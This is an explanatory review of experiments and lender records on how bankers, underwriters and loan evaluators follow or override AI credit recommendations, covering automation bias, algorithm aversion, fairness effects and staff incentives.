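Without AI, bankers did no better than chance. Their professional knowledge may have been of little use here, since bankers learn to judge who can afford a loan, and this task required predicting who would share a windfall with a stranger. They would have received 10 more points (43 cents) per loan by following the generic AI, and 7.7 more points by following the fair AI. For human-resources staff, it would have added only 1.3 sums, or about 2%, so they lost little by ignoring it.

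These comparisons may overstate the AI's performance because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for testing the models. They acknowledge that the models may perform less well on new applicants.

The two professions also differed in whom they favoured. Without AI, bankers did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, but gave more weight to income. The preference for women and Germans in the combined results therefore seems to have come mainly from human-resources staff, who gave no weight to income.

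When participants had the generic AI, their choices shifted towards men and Germans. The fair AI reduced the preference for women. Gaudeul and colleagues report these effects for both professions together, so the results don't show how much of an AI's bias would carry over into lending decisions.

The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would return 110 points and a man 105, and a banker chooses the man unless the woman seems at least 10 points better. On his own, the banker might wrongly guess 120 for her and 100 for him, and lend to her. An accurate AI would show him that the true difference is 5 points, and he would lend to the man. The experiment did not support this concern. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

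### Why both AIs had equally little influence

Two Joint Research Centre summaries of the study seem to conflict. An article on the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) page reported that people overseeing the AI "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab's later *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

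Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants in the two professions chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades and 100% if they had always followed them. They gave the fair AI no more weight than the generic one, and gave little weight to either. The generic AI still shifted some choices towards Germans.

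Participants overrode the discriminatory AI about as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which kind of system they were using. For the EU's rules on human oversight, this may be more troubling than their low rate of following advice, because a good overseer would reject more advice from a discriminatory system than from a fair one.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI, which is strong evidence that they relied on it too little. The evidence that they were averse to algorithms in particular is weaker, because no one received the same advice from a human expert, and participants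 might have ignored that too.

The design may also have encouraged participants to keep to their own views. Before making any choices, they had to state how much each characteristic mattered to them and which kind of applicant they preferred, and they then saw a table of these preferences. Someone who has just written down that she prefers well-educated applicants may be reluctant to follow an AI that gives education little weight.

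Bankers reported relying on the AI less than human-resources staff did, and rated it less fair and less accurate. But across the sample, people who reported relying on the AI more were no more likely to follow it. A lender that asked its staff how much they rely on a score could therefore get a misleading answer.

### The professionals' own explanations

The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the two professions, seven of whom also joined group discussions. Most liked the idea of using AI at work, particularly to process data. They were less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it assess "soft" qualities such as how an applicant came across in an interview. They thought they were better than an AI at judging each case on its circumstances.

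This may explain why people who are positive about AI would still override it, but it does not justify their overrides in the experiment. The researchers had calculated the interview score from five questionnaire answers, and participants could not speak to the applicant. The generic AI had used every fact participants saw, and the fair AI had left out only gender and nationality. Participants may have followed a habit that serves them well at work but could not help in this task.

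Interviewees also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Without feedback, the bankers could not tell that the AI was better than they were at this unfamiliar task.

When their idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, interviewees tended to put the company first. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In the experiment, they weren't making decisions for an employer. If a bank told the same people to follow its score unless they could justify an exception, they might follow it far more than 55% of the time, including when the score was discriminatory.

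Thirteen volunteers' accounts can't establish why 1,411 people chose as they did, and people often misjudge their own reasons. The accounts are most useful for suggesting explanations that a later experiment could test, for example by giving some participants feedback or a rule for overrides.

### Bankers who revise an AI's advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied what happens when a banker reviews an AI's advice before it reaches the customer. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They trained a model on LendingClub data to assess the loans and showed its advice to the bank's advisers, who could change it and had the final say.

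The advisers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall. If quality means the share of correct predictions, their changes must have corrected roughly as many errors as they introduced. That is better than overriding at random, which would have made a fairly accurate model's predictions worse.

The Joint Research Centre's bankers, by contrast, lost money by departing from the AI. The savings-bank advisers had a more familiar problem, since they were judging loans with an amount, a rate and a purpose. They also had to produce advice from the AI's assessment, which may have led them to take it more seriously. Both explanations are guesses, because the two experiments differ in so many other ways.

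### How customers responded to the advice

The researchers then tested the advice on customers who visited the bank. According to early results in efl insights (2022), 137 customers took part between October and December 2021. Each received €1,000 to invest in ten loans at €100 each, with a chance that the bank would carry out their decisions and pay them the result. They saw seven facts about each loan, assessed its risk and decided whether to invest. They then received advice and could change their minds.

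The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of three groups:

- The AI group received the model's original advice.
- The joint group received the advisers' revised version and learned that both a banker and an AI had worked on it.
- The "human" group also received the revised version, but the researchers presented it as a banker's advice and did not mention the AI.

Yang and colleagues found that customers' final decisions matched the joint advice more often than the pure AI advice, especially for riskier loans. They found no significant difference between the joint and "human" groups, so learning that the banker had used an AI did not put customers off.

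The overall effect is less certain than the effect on high-risk loans. In the early analysis, customers in the joint group moved their risk assessments significantly closer to the advice than the AI group did, but their investment decisions did not match the advice significantly more often. The difference in decisions was clear for high-risk loans but insignificant for low-risk ones. It was largest among customers who had first decided against investing in a high-risk loan.

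Customers who received the revised advice also predicted defaults more accurately and earned more than those who received the AI's advice. Since the revised advice was on average no worse than the AI's, Yang and colleagues attribute the higher returns to customers' greater willingness to follow it. The same willingness would increase customers' losses if the banker approved bad advice.

The field experiment could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice itself, because the joint group saw a different label from the AI group and also received advice that the bankers had revised. Adding a group that received the revised advice labelled as pure AI would have separated the two effects. The researchers decided against this because hiding the bankers' part in the advice could have been unethical.

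A further online experiment tested why a banker's involvement matters. Participants followed joint advice mainly because having a person involved reassured them emotionally, particularly when an investment felt uncertain. They did not seem to follow it because they expected a person and an AI to produce better advice together. A banker's name can therefore make advice more persuasive even if the banker has not improved it.

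This matters for lenders too, though the customers in the experiment were investors, not borrowers. An applicant who hears that a loan officer reviewed her rejection may be less inclined to contest it, even if the officer only confirmed the score. The savings-bank experiment did not test this, and applicants who need money may be harder to reassure than investors who are spending someone else's money.

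### How professionals differ from lay participants

Experiments with lay participants leave open whether professional lenders would know how to use a score. The loan specialists had 12 years' experience on average, but the AI's probability estimate raised their accuracy by only about 2 points and left them some 10 points below the benchmark. Their experience evidently had not taught them how much weight to give the estimate.

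The professionals also seem to have erred more by relying too little on the AI than by relying too much. In the pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, lay participants who saw only a recommendation followed it about 74% of the time. The Joint Research Centre's professionals chose the applicant the AI recommended about 55% of the time, even when the recommendation was strong. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but both the specialists and the bankers ignored advice that would have helped them. Professionals have more confidence in their own methods, and in these experiments that confidence was often misplaced.

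Constructed cases leave out much of what makes a professional's judgement valuable, so these experiments don't show that loan officers in general are too independent. As in the lay experiments, participants had only a short file to go on, so overrides that would have been sensible after an interview were errors here.

The experiments also lacked the time pressure of a normal workload. The loan specialists could take as long as they liked over each application, and the Joint Research Centre excluded participants who finished in under five minutes. Some of those people were probably careless, but a loan officer with many files to clear may work in much the same way. If automation bias comes partly from a wish to save effort, it should be most common among hurried staff, whom these experiments were least likely to include.

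Participants also had no sales or risk targets. The loan specialists earned the same ten cents for a correct approval as for a correct denial. An officer whose pay depends on the number of loans she makes has a reason to override rejections and to accept approvals without much checking. An officer whose manager counts defaults has the opposite incentive. Either officer could appear to trust or distrust the algorithm when she is responding to her target.

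Finally, a wrong decision had almost no consequences for the person who made it. The specialists earned about $108,000 a year on average, and the 4-point advantage of the best signal over the probability was worth about 24 cents across 60 decisions. In a bank, an officer who overrides a rejection may have to explain herself if the borrower defaults, whereas one who followed the score can point to it. An officer at a mortgage lender may also follow a recommendation she believes is wrong because, as Dreyfuss and Hoong point out, the recommendations of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software affect how easily the lender can resell a loan.

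## Randomised trials inside lenders

The professionals in those experiments risked only a few cents and judged short, prepared files. Some lenders have run trials on live applications, where the decisions involved real loans that borrowers later repaid or defaulted on. Random assignment is especially valuable in these trials because a lender might otherwise give the algorithm the easy applications and its staff the hard ones.

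### Car loans with and without a human underwriter

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US lender that buys loans from car dealers. When a customer needs a loan, lenders bid for it. An employee called an underwriter assesses the risk, decides whether to bid, and sets the interest rate and other terms. Borrowers paid an average rate of about 19%, and more than a fifth defaulted.

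In 2013 the lender introduced software that could do the underwriter's whole job, and gave each application an equal chance of going to the software or to a person. Jansen and colleagues report that the lender assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, and that these led to about 140,000 loans.

| | Loans underwritten by people | Difference for the machine's loans | Relative difference |
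|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Profit as a share of the amount invested | 26.4% | +2.7 points | 10.2% higher |
| Default rate | about 23.5% | −1.6 points | 6.8% lower |
| Interest rate | about 18.7% | +0.44 points | about 2.4% higher |

The researchers calculated profit as

profit ratio = (present value of payments and recoveries − amount invested) / amount invested

where recoveries are what the lender gets back after a default, for instance by selling the car. On $10,000 invested, people earned about $2,640 and the machine about $2,910.

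When the data ended, only about 19,000 loans had run their full term. Most were still running or had closed early. For unfinished loans, the researchers estimated future defaults with a model trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier records. That model was only moderately accurate, but the result does not seem to depend on its estimates, since the machine's advantage was 2.5 points on the loans that had run their full term.

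Some of the extra profit came from borrowers, because the machine charged about 0.3 points more than people did for loans with similar characteristics. One would expect higher instalments to cause more defaults, so the lower default rate suggests that the machine also assessed risk more accurately.

This trial compared underwriters with a machine, but none of the underwriters worked with the machine's advice, so it provides no direct evidence about automation bias or over-reliance. An underwriter who always followed the machine's assessment would have matched its results, and one who sometimes overrode it might have done better or worse.

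### Where the gap opened

The machine's advantage was largest for the riskiest borrowers. Among people with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, its loans earned 5.3 percentage points more profit. The gap was 2.6 points among those with high scores and low debts, and the smallest gap in any group was 1.8 points. The machine therefore did better in every group, according to the appendix by Jansen and colleagues, although the published summary describes performance on simple, low-risk loans as similar.

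In the trial by Jansen and colleagues, the machine's profit advantage over human underwriters was larger on more difficult loans. They measured difficulty by how far a statistical model's default predictions had typically missed for similar loans in the past. The result counts against a common defence of human underwriting, that people are useful on difficult files because a formula may miss something.

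One explanation is that people struggle to combine many facts. The lender gave its underwriters guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set one interest rate for each tier. A borrower who only just qualified for a tier got the same rate as the safest borrower in it. The machine instead put the facts into an equation that the lender had estimated by regression. Part of the gap may also reflect the coarseness of the tiers, in which case better guidelines would have narrowed it.

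The underwriters' incentives are another possible explanation. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, for example $12,500 on a $10,000 car. An underwriter needed an exception to go above that threshold and had to charge more, which made the bid less likely to win. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below the threshold, and those borrowers had weaker credit records than the underwriters' other borrowers with similar loan-to-value ratios.

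The loans just below the cut-off turned out badly. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points on these loans, compared with 2.3 points on loans slightly further away, and after 36 months its advantage in default rates was 8 points larger on the first group. The cluster is good evidence that people were working around a rule, because an inability to combine facts is unlikely to produce a cluster at one particular number.

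Indarte (2021), discussing an earlier version of *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, reports that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. She notes that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the wider gap on those loans could reflect incentives as much as ability, and the trial cannot fully separate the two.

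Indarte also points out that the data lacked the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would have helped confirm that the people and the machine received similar applications. The machine accounted for about 49% of the loans, so it does not appear to have achieved its results by lending to far fewer people. She also asks whether an algorithm would do worse where soft information matters more, such as in small-business lending. This trial cannot show whether it would.

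### Microloan evaluators who could see the machine's reasons

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang report a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian company that makes microloans (very small loans). They varied how much information the company's evaluators had about each applicant, whether the evaluators worked with a machine-learning model, and whether they saw an explanation of the model's assessment.

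With limited information, an evaluator saw 12 facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. With rich information, she saw about 60 more. These included online shopping, phone use, purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online gaming, and location data showing how often the applicant visited places such as shopping centres and hospitals. *Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Arizona State University, where Lu works, gives these default rates:

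| Who made the decision | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---:|
| The company before it introduced AI | – | nearly 12.8% |
| People alone | Rich | 10.6% |
| Machine alone | Rich | 5.2% |
| People with the machine and its explanations | Rich | 3.1% |

The default rate when evaluators and the machine worked together was 2.1 percentage points lower than with the machine alone and 7.5 points lower than with evaluators alone. The machine alone would have achieved 5.4 of those 7.5 points, but adding evaluators still cut its already low default rate by about two fifths.

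Explanations reduced defaults much less when people saw only the limited set of 12 facts. Their default rate was only about 2.5 points lower than that of people who saw the same facts and had no help. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that people significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone when they had both rich information and explanations, but added nothing to the machine's results when they had only one of the two.

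A low default rate can also mean that evaluators refused more people. In the earlier examples, the lender gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default. If a machine approves 1,000 loans and 5.2% default, the lender earns 948 × 100 − 52 × 600 = 63,600. At a default rate of 3.1%, each loan earns 78.3 on average, so the evaluators would have to approve at least 813 loans for the lender to earn more in total. *Better together* reports neither the approval rates nor the number of loans, so both the commercial value and the precision of the 2.1-point improvement are uncertain.

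Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to "active rethinking". In their account, seeing a large set of facts along with the reasons for the model's assessment prompted evaluators to connect a new fact with others they had overlooked. For example, a model might give an applicant a lower score because of her phone use. Seeing this, an evaluator might check her shopping and travel records, realise that she has just moved to another city for work, and approve the loan.

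The evaluators did this by finding a better use for recorded data, not by drawing on private knowledge such as an interview or a document that the model cannot read. This may help explain why their results look so much better than those of lay people, whose agreement with wrong advice often rose when they saw explanations. The lay participants had little more than a handful of facts to check an explanation against.

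Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine cases whose facts form no clear pattern, where they think people can correct its mistakes. The German banks with traffic-light models do roughly the opposite, sending analysts the yellow cases near the cut-off. A score near the cut-off does not show that a person can improve the decision.

### Effects on the gender gap

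The microloan model treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they are more likely to play such games. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, evaluators who saw the model's explanations tended to reduce this bias. Lu and Zhang likewise report that active rethinking shrank the gender gaps.

The reason the gaps shrank is less clear. Evaluators may have noticed that gaming was a poor reason to prefer an applicant, and they may also have had preferences of their own. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) analysed records from a micro-lending platform and estimated that its human evaluators were biased in favour of women. In the researchers' simulations, removing that bias increased profit, mainly because the platform approved more men who would repay. If Lu and Zhang's evaluators were similarly biased, this would have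 partly offset the model's bias towards men, and the gap could have narrowed even if they judged individual applicants no more accurately.

The fall in the default rate is evidence against the idea that evaluators simply replaced one bias with another. But they may have made better decisions on some files and shown a general preference for women on others.

### Disagreeing at the right time

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, also gave evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's reasons. They focused on when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations.

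Evaluators disagreed more with the algorithm when their way of judging applicants differed from its method, but the extra disagreement did not improve the results. For example, an evaluator who focuses on job history will often reach a different answer from a model that relies on phone use, but her answer is not necessarily right.

Wang and colleagues found that a more useful trigger was algorithm self-contradiction, their term for cases where the algorithm's stated reasons conflict. It prompted people to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so when the algorithm was wrong. For example, a system might recommend rejecting an applicant and list three main factors: a missed payment, a long record of repaying on time, and low debts. The last two appear to support approval. An evaluator can spot this conflict without knowing how the model works, and it gives her a reason to examine the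 file more closely.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about the experiment, Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. The gains came from relatively few cases. Showing people the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often they overrode it, but it made their overrides more selective. Lu gives no override rate, but he says too much disagreement made decisions worse. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that the more accurate the algorithm is, the fewer overrides a person can make before she is bound to do worse than it.

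Lu also reports that the collaboration reduced false rejections without significantly increasing false approvals, and that the gains did not come from a general change in approval standards. The fairness benefit he emphasises is this reduction in false rejections, which applies to qualified applicants of any sex. Lenders normally cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the strength of the claim depends on how the researchers counted false rejections, which Lu does not explain in the interview.

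If the finding holds, lenders would have a practical alternative to telling staff to be sceptical. Their software could flag recommendations whose main reasons conflict and send those files to a person. Many applicants have both strengths and weaknesses, so even good models sometimes produce mixed reasons. A flag would therefore justify a closer look, but not an automatic override.

### One microloan experiment or two?

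*1 + 1 > 2?* and *The Power of Disagreement* may describe the same experiment. Both list Lu and Zhang as authors, study microloan evaluators, and vary the amount of information and whether explanations are given. Their results are also consistent, since the benefit of involving people depended on the combination of information and explanations.

But neither paper's summary identifies the other as a source of its data, and the team has run more than one study of this kind. Lu and Zhang had earlier worked with Beibei Li on a large field experiment on microloans, which showed that data from phones and internet use improved predictions of default. The overlap is likely but unproven. It is safer to count the two papers as one experiment analysed in two ways, in which case their agreement adds little confidence that another lender would get the same result.

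Some independent evidence comes from LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification after its algorithm had assessed them. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and finds that verification led to higher interest rates on average. The reviewers' changes to the rates predicted default better than the algorithm's assessment alone, which suggests that the reviewers learned something useful.

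### A slider for trade-credit suppliers

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a trial in trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods to another business and lets it pay later. This is not consumer lending, and the suppliers often know their customers well. They may see a customer's orders, visit its premises and hear about its plans months before anything appears in a credit file.

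The trial included 428 suppliers that used a scoring service called Credit2B, and close to 500,000 business customers. A neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late and turned the result into a score from 0 to 100. The service also recommended a credit line, the most a customer should owe at one time. It based this line on the customer's trade volume and reduced it as the score fell below 100.

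At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider with its marker set at the recommended credit line. These suppliers could move the marker towards "conservative" or "aggressive" to reflect their expertise and private information. The other suppliers still saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Suppliers without the slider could already lend more or less than the recommendation, although many had to work within controls set by their employers. The trial therefore compared more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues estimated its effect as

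effect = change among suppliers with the slider − change among suppliers without it

For example, if late payment fell by 3 points among suppliers with the slider and by 1 point among the rest, the estimated effect would be a 2-point reduction. Subtracting the second change removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a busy season.

The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were on average much larger than their reductions. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers.

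The improvement came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk for publicly traded firms or for private firms with social media accounts. The suppliers apparently helped when the model had little information about the borrower.

The suppliers with the slider seemed to make worse decisions about customers whom several suppliers were competing to serve. They took on more credit risk than the control group, but their later sales also rose more. That trade-off may be reasonable for a supplier. If goods cost $700 to produce and sell for $1,000 on credit, the supplier gains $300 when the customer pays and loses $700 when the customer doesn't, so the sale breaks even at a default risk of 30%. The scoring model predicted late payment and did not factor in the profit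 on a sale.

The trial covered only about three months after the slider appeared, which is too short to show how discretion affects losses over a full business cycle. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board, which the paper discloses. The instructions probably helped as well, because they told suppliers to move the slider if they had information of their own. Staff who were told only that they could change the score might make many more adjustments based on a hunch.

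### A score for credit committees in Colombia

For *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015), Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to very small businesses averaged less than $1,300. Most of these businesses had no audited accounts, so loan officers collected the facts in person. To estimate a restaurant's sales, an officer might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the average price of a meal.

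The officer then took the application to a committee that included the branch manager. If the committee couldn't decide, it could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer out for more information. Both options were expensive for the bank and let the committee avoid responsibility for a difficult loan.

During a four-month pilot in eight urban branches, the researchers randomly assigned applications to one of three procedures:

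- The committee decided without a credit score, as usual.
- The committee saw the score while it considered the application.
- The committee recorded an interim decision before it saw the score, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then change its mind.

When committees saw a score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. They also spent more time on each application, especially difficult ones such as requests for larger loans. This is the opposite of what you would expect if people put in less effort when they share a task with a machine.

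The third procedure helps separate two possible effects of a score: it may give the committee information, or it may change how hard the committee works because someone can now compare its decision with a number. About 75% of the increase in decisions under this procedure came before the committee had seen the score, so most of the benefit could not have come from information in the score. The score could also add little new information, because the bank's model used the same facts that the committee had in the file.

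Committees almost never changed an interim decision after they saw the score. Judging by loan size and default rates, their decisions were no worse than those of committees that had seen the score from the start. The bank did not tie pay to the score, so Paravisini and Schoar suggest that reputation may explain the extra effort. A committee member might hesitate to approve a loan to a restaurant based on an officer's visit, but feel safer if a score will soon support the decision.

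Committees may also have made some of the early decisions because an interim decision was reversible, and so easier to give than a final one. They hardly ever reversed these decisions, so they seem to have taken them seriously, but the option to reverse them was still a difference from the usual procedure.

Paravisini and Schoar also compared the pilot branches with similar branches that had no scores. Default rates fell and profits rose in the pilot branches, while the number of loans approved did not change. The researchers did not assign branches at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of applications within committees. It still gives some reassurance that committees did not start to ignore soft information once they had a score.

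By the fourth month, committees were also reaching more decisions on applications without a score. They may have learned to guess what the score would be. If so, comparing applications with and without scores understates the effect of scores on output.

The trial offers only limited evidence about over-reliance. Officers screened applicants before presenting them to the committees, which rejected very few. The main change was that committees stopped postponing decisions. The researchers did not measure how often committees followed incorrect scores.

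### Why people helped in some trials and lost in others

People can make worse lending decisions than an algorithm and still be useful for correcting it. In the microloan trial, people working alone had twice the machine's default rate, but people working with the machine did better than it did alone. The first result is consistent with the car-loan trial, where underwriters did worse than the lender's software, which may seem to show that lenders should remove people. The second is consistent with the trade-credit trial, which may seem to show that lenders should keep them.

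Whether a reviewer can correct an algorithm's assessment depends partly on what she knows. The suppliers improved their credit risk only for firms with little public data. The Colombian officers had soft information, but they had already written much of it into the file the bank used to calculate the score. The microloan evaluators had the same recorded facts as the algorithm and needed an explanation of its assessment to find its errors. The car loan underwriters saw neither the assessment nor an explanation of it, so even a perceptive one could not look for mistakes.

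Incentives also mattered. Car underwriters and suppliers both took more risk to win business from competitors. The supplier's profit on each extra sale could pay for some defaults, but the car lender had only the income from the loan, and its underwriter earned a commission when the bid won. If the lender had given its underwriters a slider instead of replacing them, they could have used it to bring more risky loans in just below 125%.

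The trials also differed in how often people had to exercise judgement. A car underwriter decided on every application sent to her, so her weaknesses affected all of them, including the many that a formula handles well. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers and started with a recommended credit line for each. It could accept most of these recommendations and adjust the lines of the few customers it knew something about. The microloan evaluators likewise did best when they left most recommendations unchanged. In Colombia, the committee had no recommendation to override, and it made its own decision first in the procedure that revealed most about its effort.

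## Records and interviews from lenders that use algorithmic recommendations

A lender's records can show how staff use an algorithm's advice in ordinary business. The lender, rather than researchers running a trial, decides who sees the advice and how far they can depart from it. The drawback is that researchers must estimate what would have happened if the staff had followed the advice.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

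The most detailed records come from small-business credit, so the results may not carry over to consumer loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender in Zhejiang, China, that gives small-business owners credit lines averaging about ¥162,000, or roughly $22,000. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions and let them make the final decisions. A new cap on interest rates, 24% for this lender, had limited how much it could charge risky borrowers. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

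An employee called a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form. The AI combines the form with more than 20,000 other variables and recommends approval or rejection. In either case, it also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The system then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer makes the final decision and must write down her reasons.

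These officers have far more freedom than the front-desk staff at the German banks. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. Compared with the AI's recommendations, the officers on average lent 27% more, charged 3.6 percentage points less interest and gave borrowers eight months longer to repay.

The 61% is not an override rate, because calculating one would also require the applications that officers refused, and Chinese privacy law does not allow the lender to keep those. Officers approved about 11,300 applications in the sample that the AI would have rejected, but the researchers cannot tell from the records whether that was half of the AI's rejections or a tenth.

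### Estimating what the officers added

Chen and colleagues compare the profit on each loan with the profit they think the lender would have made on the AI's terms:

officer's contribution (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount borrowed

The researchers calculate profit from payments and recoveries, as in the car-loan trial. In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest. The officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew ¥100,000 of it, which earned the lender ¥5,933. The researchers assume that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much. They estimate that ¥50,000 at the AI's higher rate would have earned ¥3,491. The officer's contribution is therefore (5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000, or 2.44%.

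The researchers assume that if the AI had recommended rejection, the lender would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else, at the average rate on the previous month's loans.

By this measure, officers' changes to the AI's terms increased profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount borrowed. Average profit was ¥13,153 per loan, compared with an estimated ¥12,109 on the AI's terms. The effect varied widely, and the changes lowered estimated profit on about 43% of loans.

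The small average gain depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They assume that borrowers would have repaid the same share of the money on the AI's terms. If an officer approves someone the AI rejected and the borrower fails to repay, the calculation therefore counts part of that loss against the AI, which favours the officers. But some borrowers might have gone to a competitor if offered the AI's higher rate, so the estimate may also credit the AI with loans it would have lost.

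Much of the officers' contribution also came from lending more. Differences in loan amount explain over a third of the variation in contributions. Most borrowers repaid, so a larger loan usually earned more. But when a lender has limited funds, a larger loan to one borrower leaves less for others, and the calculation includes this effect only where the AI recommended rejection.

Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications do not affect their comparison. According to the lender, officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves, so both the AI and the officer rejected nearly all the missing applicants. This is a reasonable defence when measuring how often officers disagree with the AI. But the data omit cases in which officers wrongly accepted the AI's rejection, so the records cannot show over-reliance on advice to reject.

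They also provide little evidence about over-reliance on advice to approve. About 16% of the loans in the sample went into default, which the lender defines as a payment more than ten days late, but the lender seldom loses the money it lent. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business partners before the company sues. Losses were too rare for the researchers to test whether the officers' changes made them more or less likely.

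### When officers did better or worse than the AI

The differences between kinds of loans are more informative than the average. The researchers compared the officers' contribution on loans with and without each of 12 features, controlling for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. They also split the results at 1 July 2024, when the lender changed how it evaluated its officers. The table gives the difference in contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

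| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
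| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan in a busy hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
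| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows concern soft information, which the researchers found mostly in the officers' written reasons. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a rise in debt came from a house renovation that was now complete. A comment about family support was associated with about ¥460 more profit, relative to the AI's terms, per ¥100,000 borrowed. The AI did not have this information, whereas it did have the facts in most experiments.

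Personal ties had the opposite effect. The officers' contribution was one point lower on loans to borrowers from their own home province, even though they might be expected to know more about these borrowers. Favouritism seems the more likely explanation, although a shared province is a very rough sign of a personal connection.

Targets also mattered. The lender shows each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers contributed less when they had approved fewer loans that day than was typical by the same time in the previous week. An officer who is behind has a reason to approve a doubtful application, whatever she thinks of the AI.

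Officers contributed less during busy hours, from 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. Over the whole year, the figures imply an average contribution of roughly 0.27% outside those hours and 0.04% within them. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to mental fatigue. An officer who accepted the AI's terms on a loan it had approved would score zero, so the drop could mean that tired officers relied more on the AI, as theories of automation bias would predict, or that they changed its terms carelessly. The random assignment of applications to officers doesn't resolve this question, because it did not determine the hour at which an officer approved each loan.

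### Paying officers for loan quality

Before July 2024, the officers received a salary and a bonus, and their evaluation did not explicitly consider whether borrowers repaid. The new system gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on her loans from the previous 12 months.

The penalties associated with a shared home province and with remote areas then each shrank by about four fifths. Comments about family support and business prospects became more valuable. One would expect these changes if officers took more care. But the penalty for being behind on approvals grew, perhaps because volume still counted for half of the evaluation. The penalties for borrowers with other loans, requests for documents and busy hours grew too, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy may have worsened algorithm aversion and fatigue.

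An officer whose pay depends on defaults also has good reason to offer less to someone who already owes money elsewhere. If that borrower repays, the officer's caution lowers the lender's profit and looks like a mistake. So the new incentive may explain the larger penalty for these borrowers, even if the officers' view of the AI did not change.

The comparison has no control group. At about the same time, the lender separated the department that approved loans from the one that sought applicants. The two had previously shared an executive. The officers had also gained several months' experience with the AI. Either change could account for some of the difference.

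### Aversion or sensible checking?

Chen and colleagues treat two features as signs of algorithm aversion: a request for documents that the AI has already processed, such as a business licence or bank statements, and the presence of loans from other lenders. They argue that the AI is better at such complicated cases, so officers should not change its recommendation.

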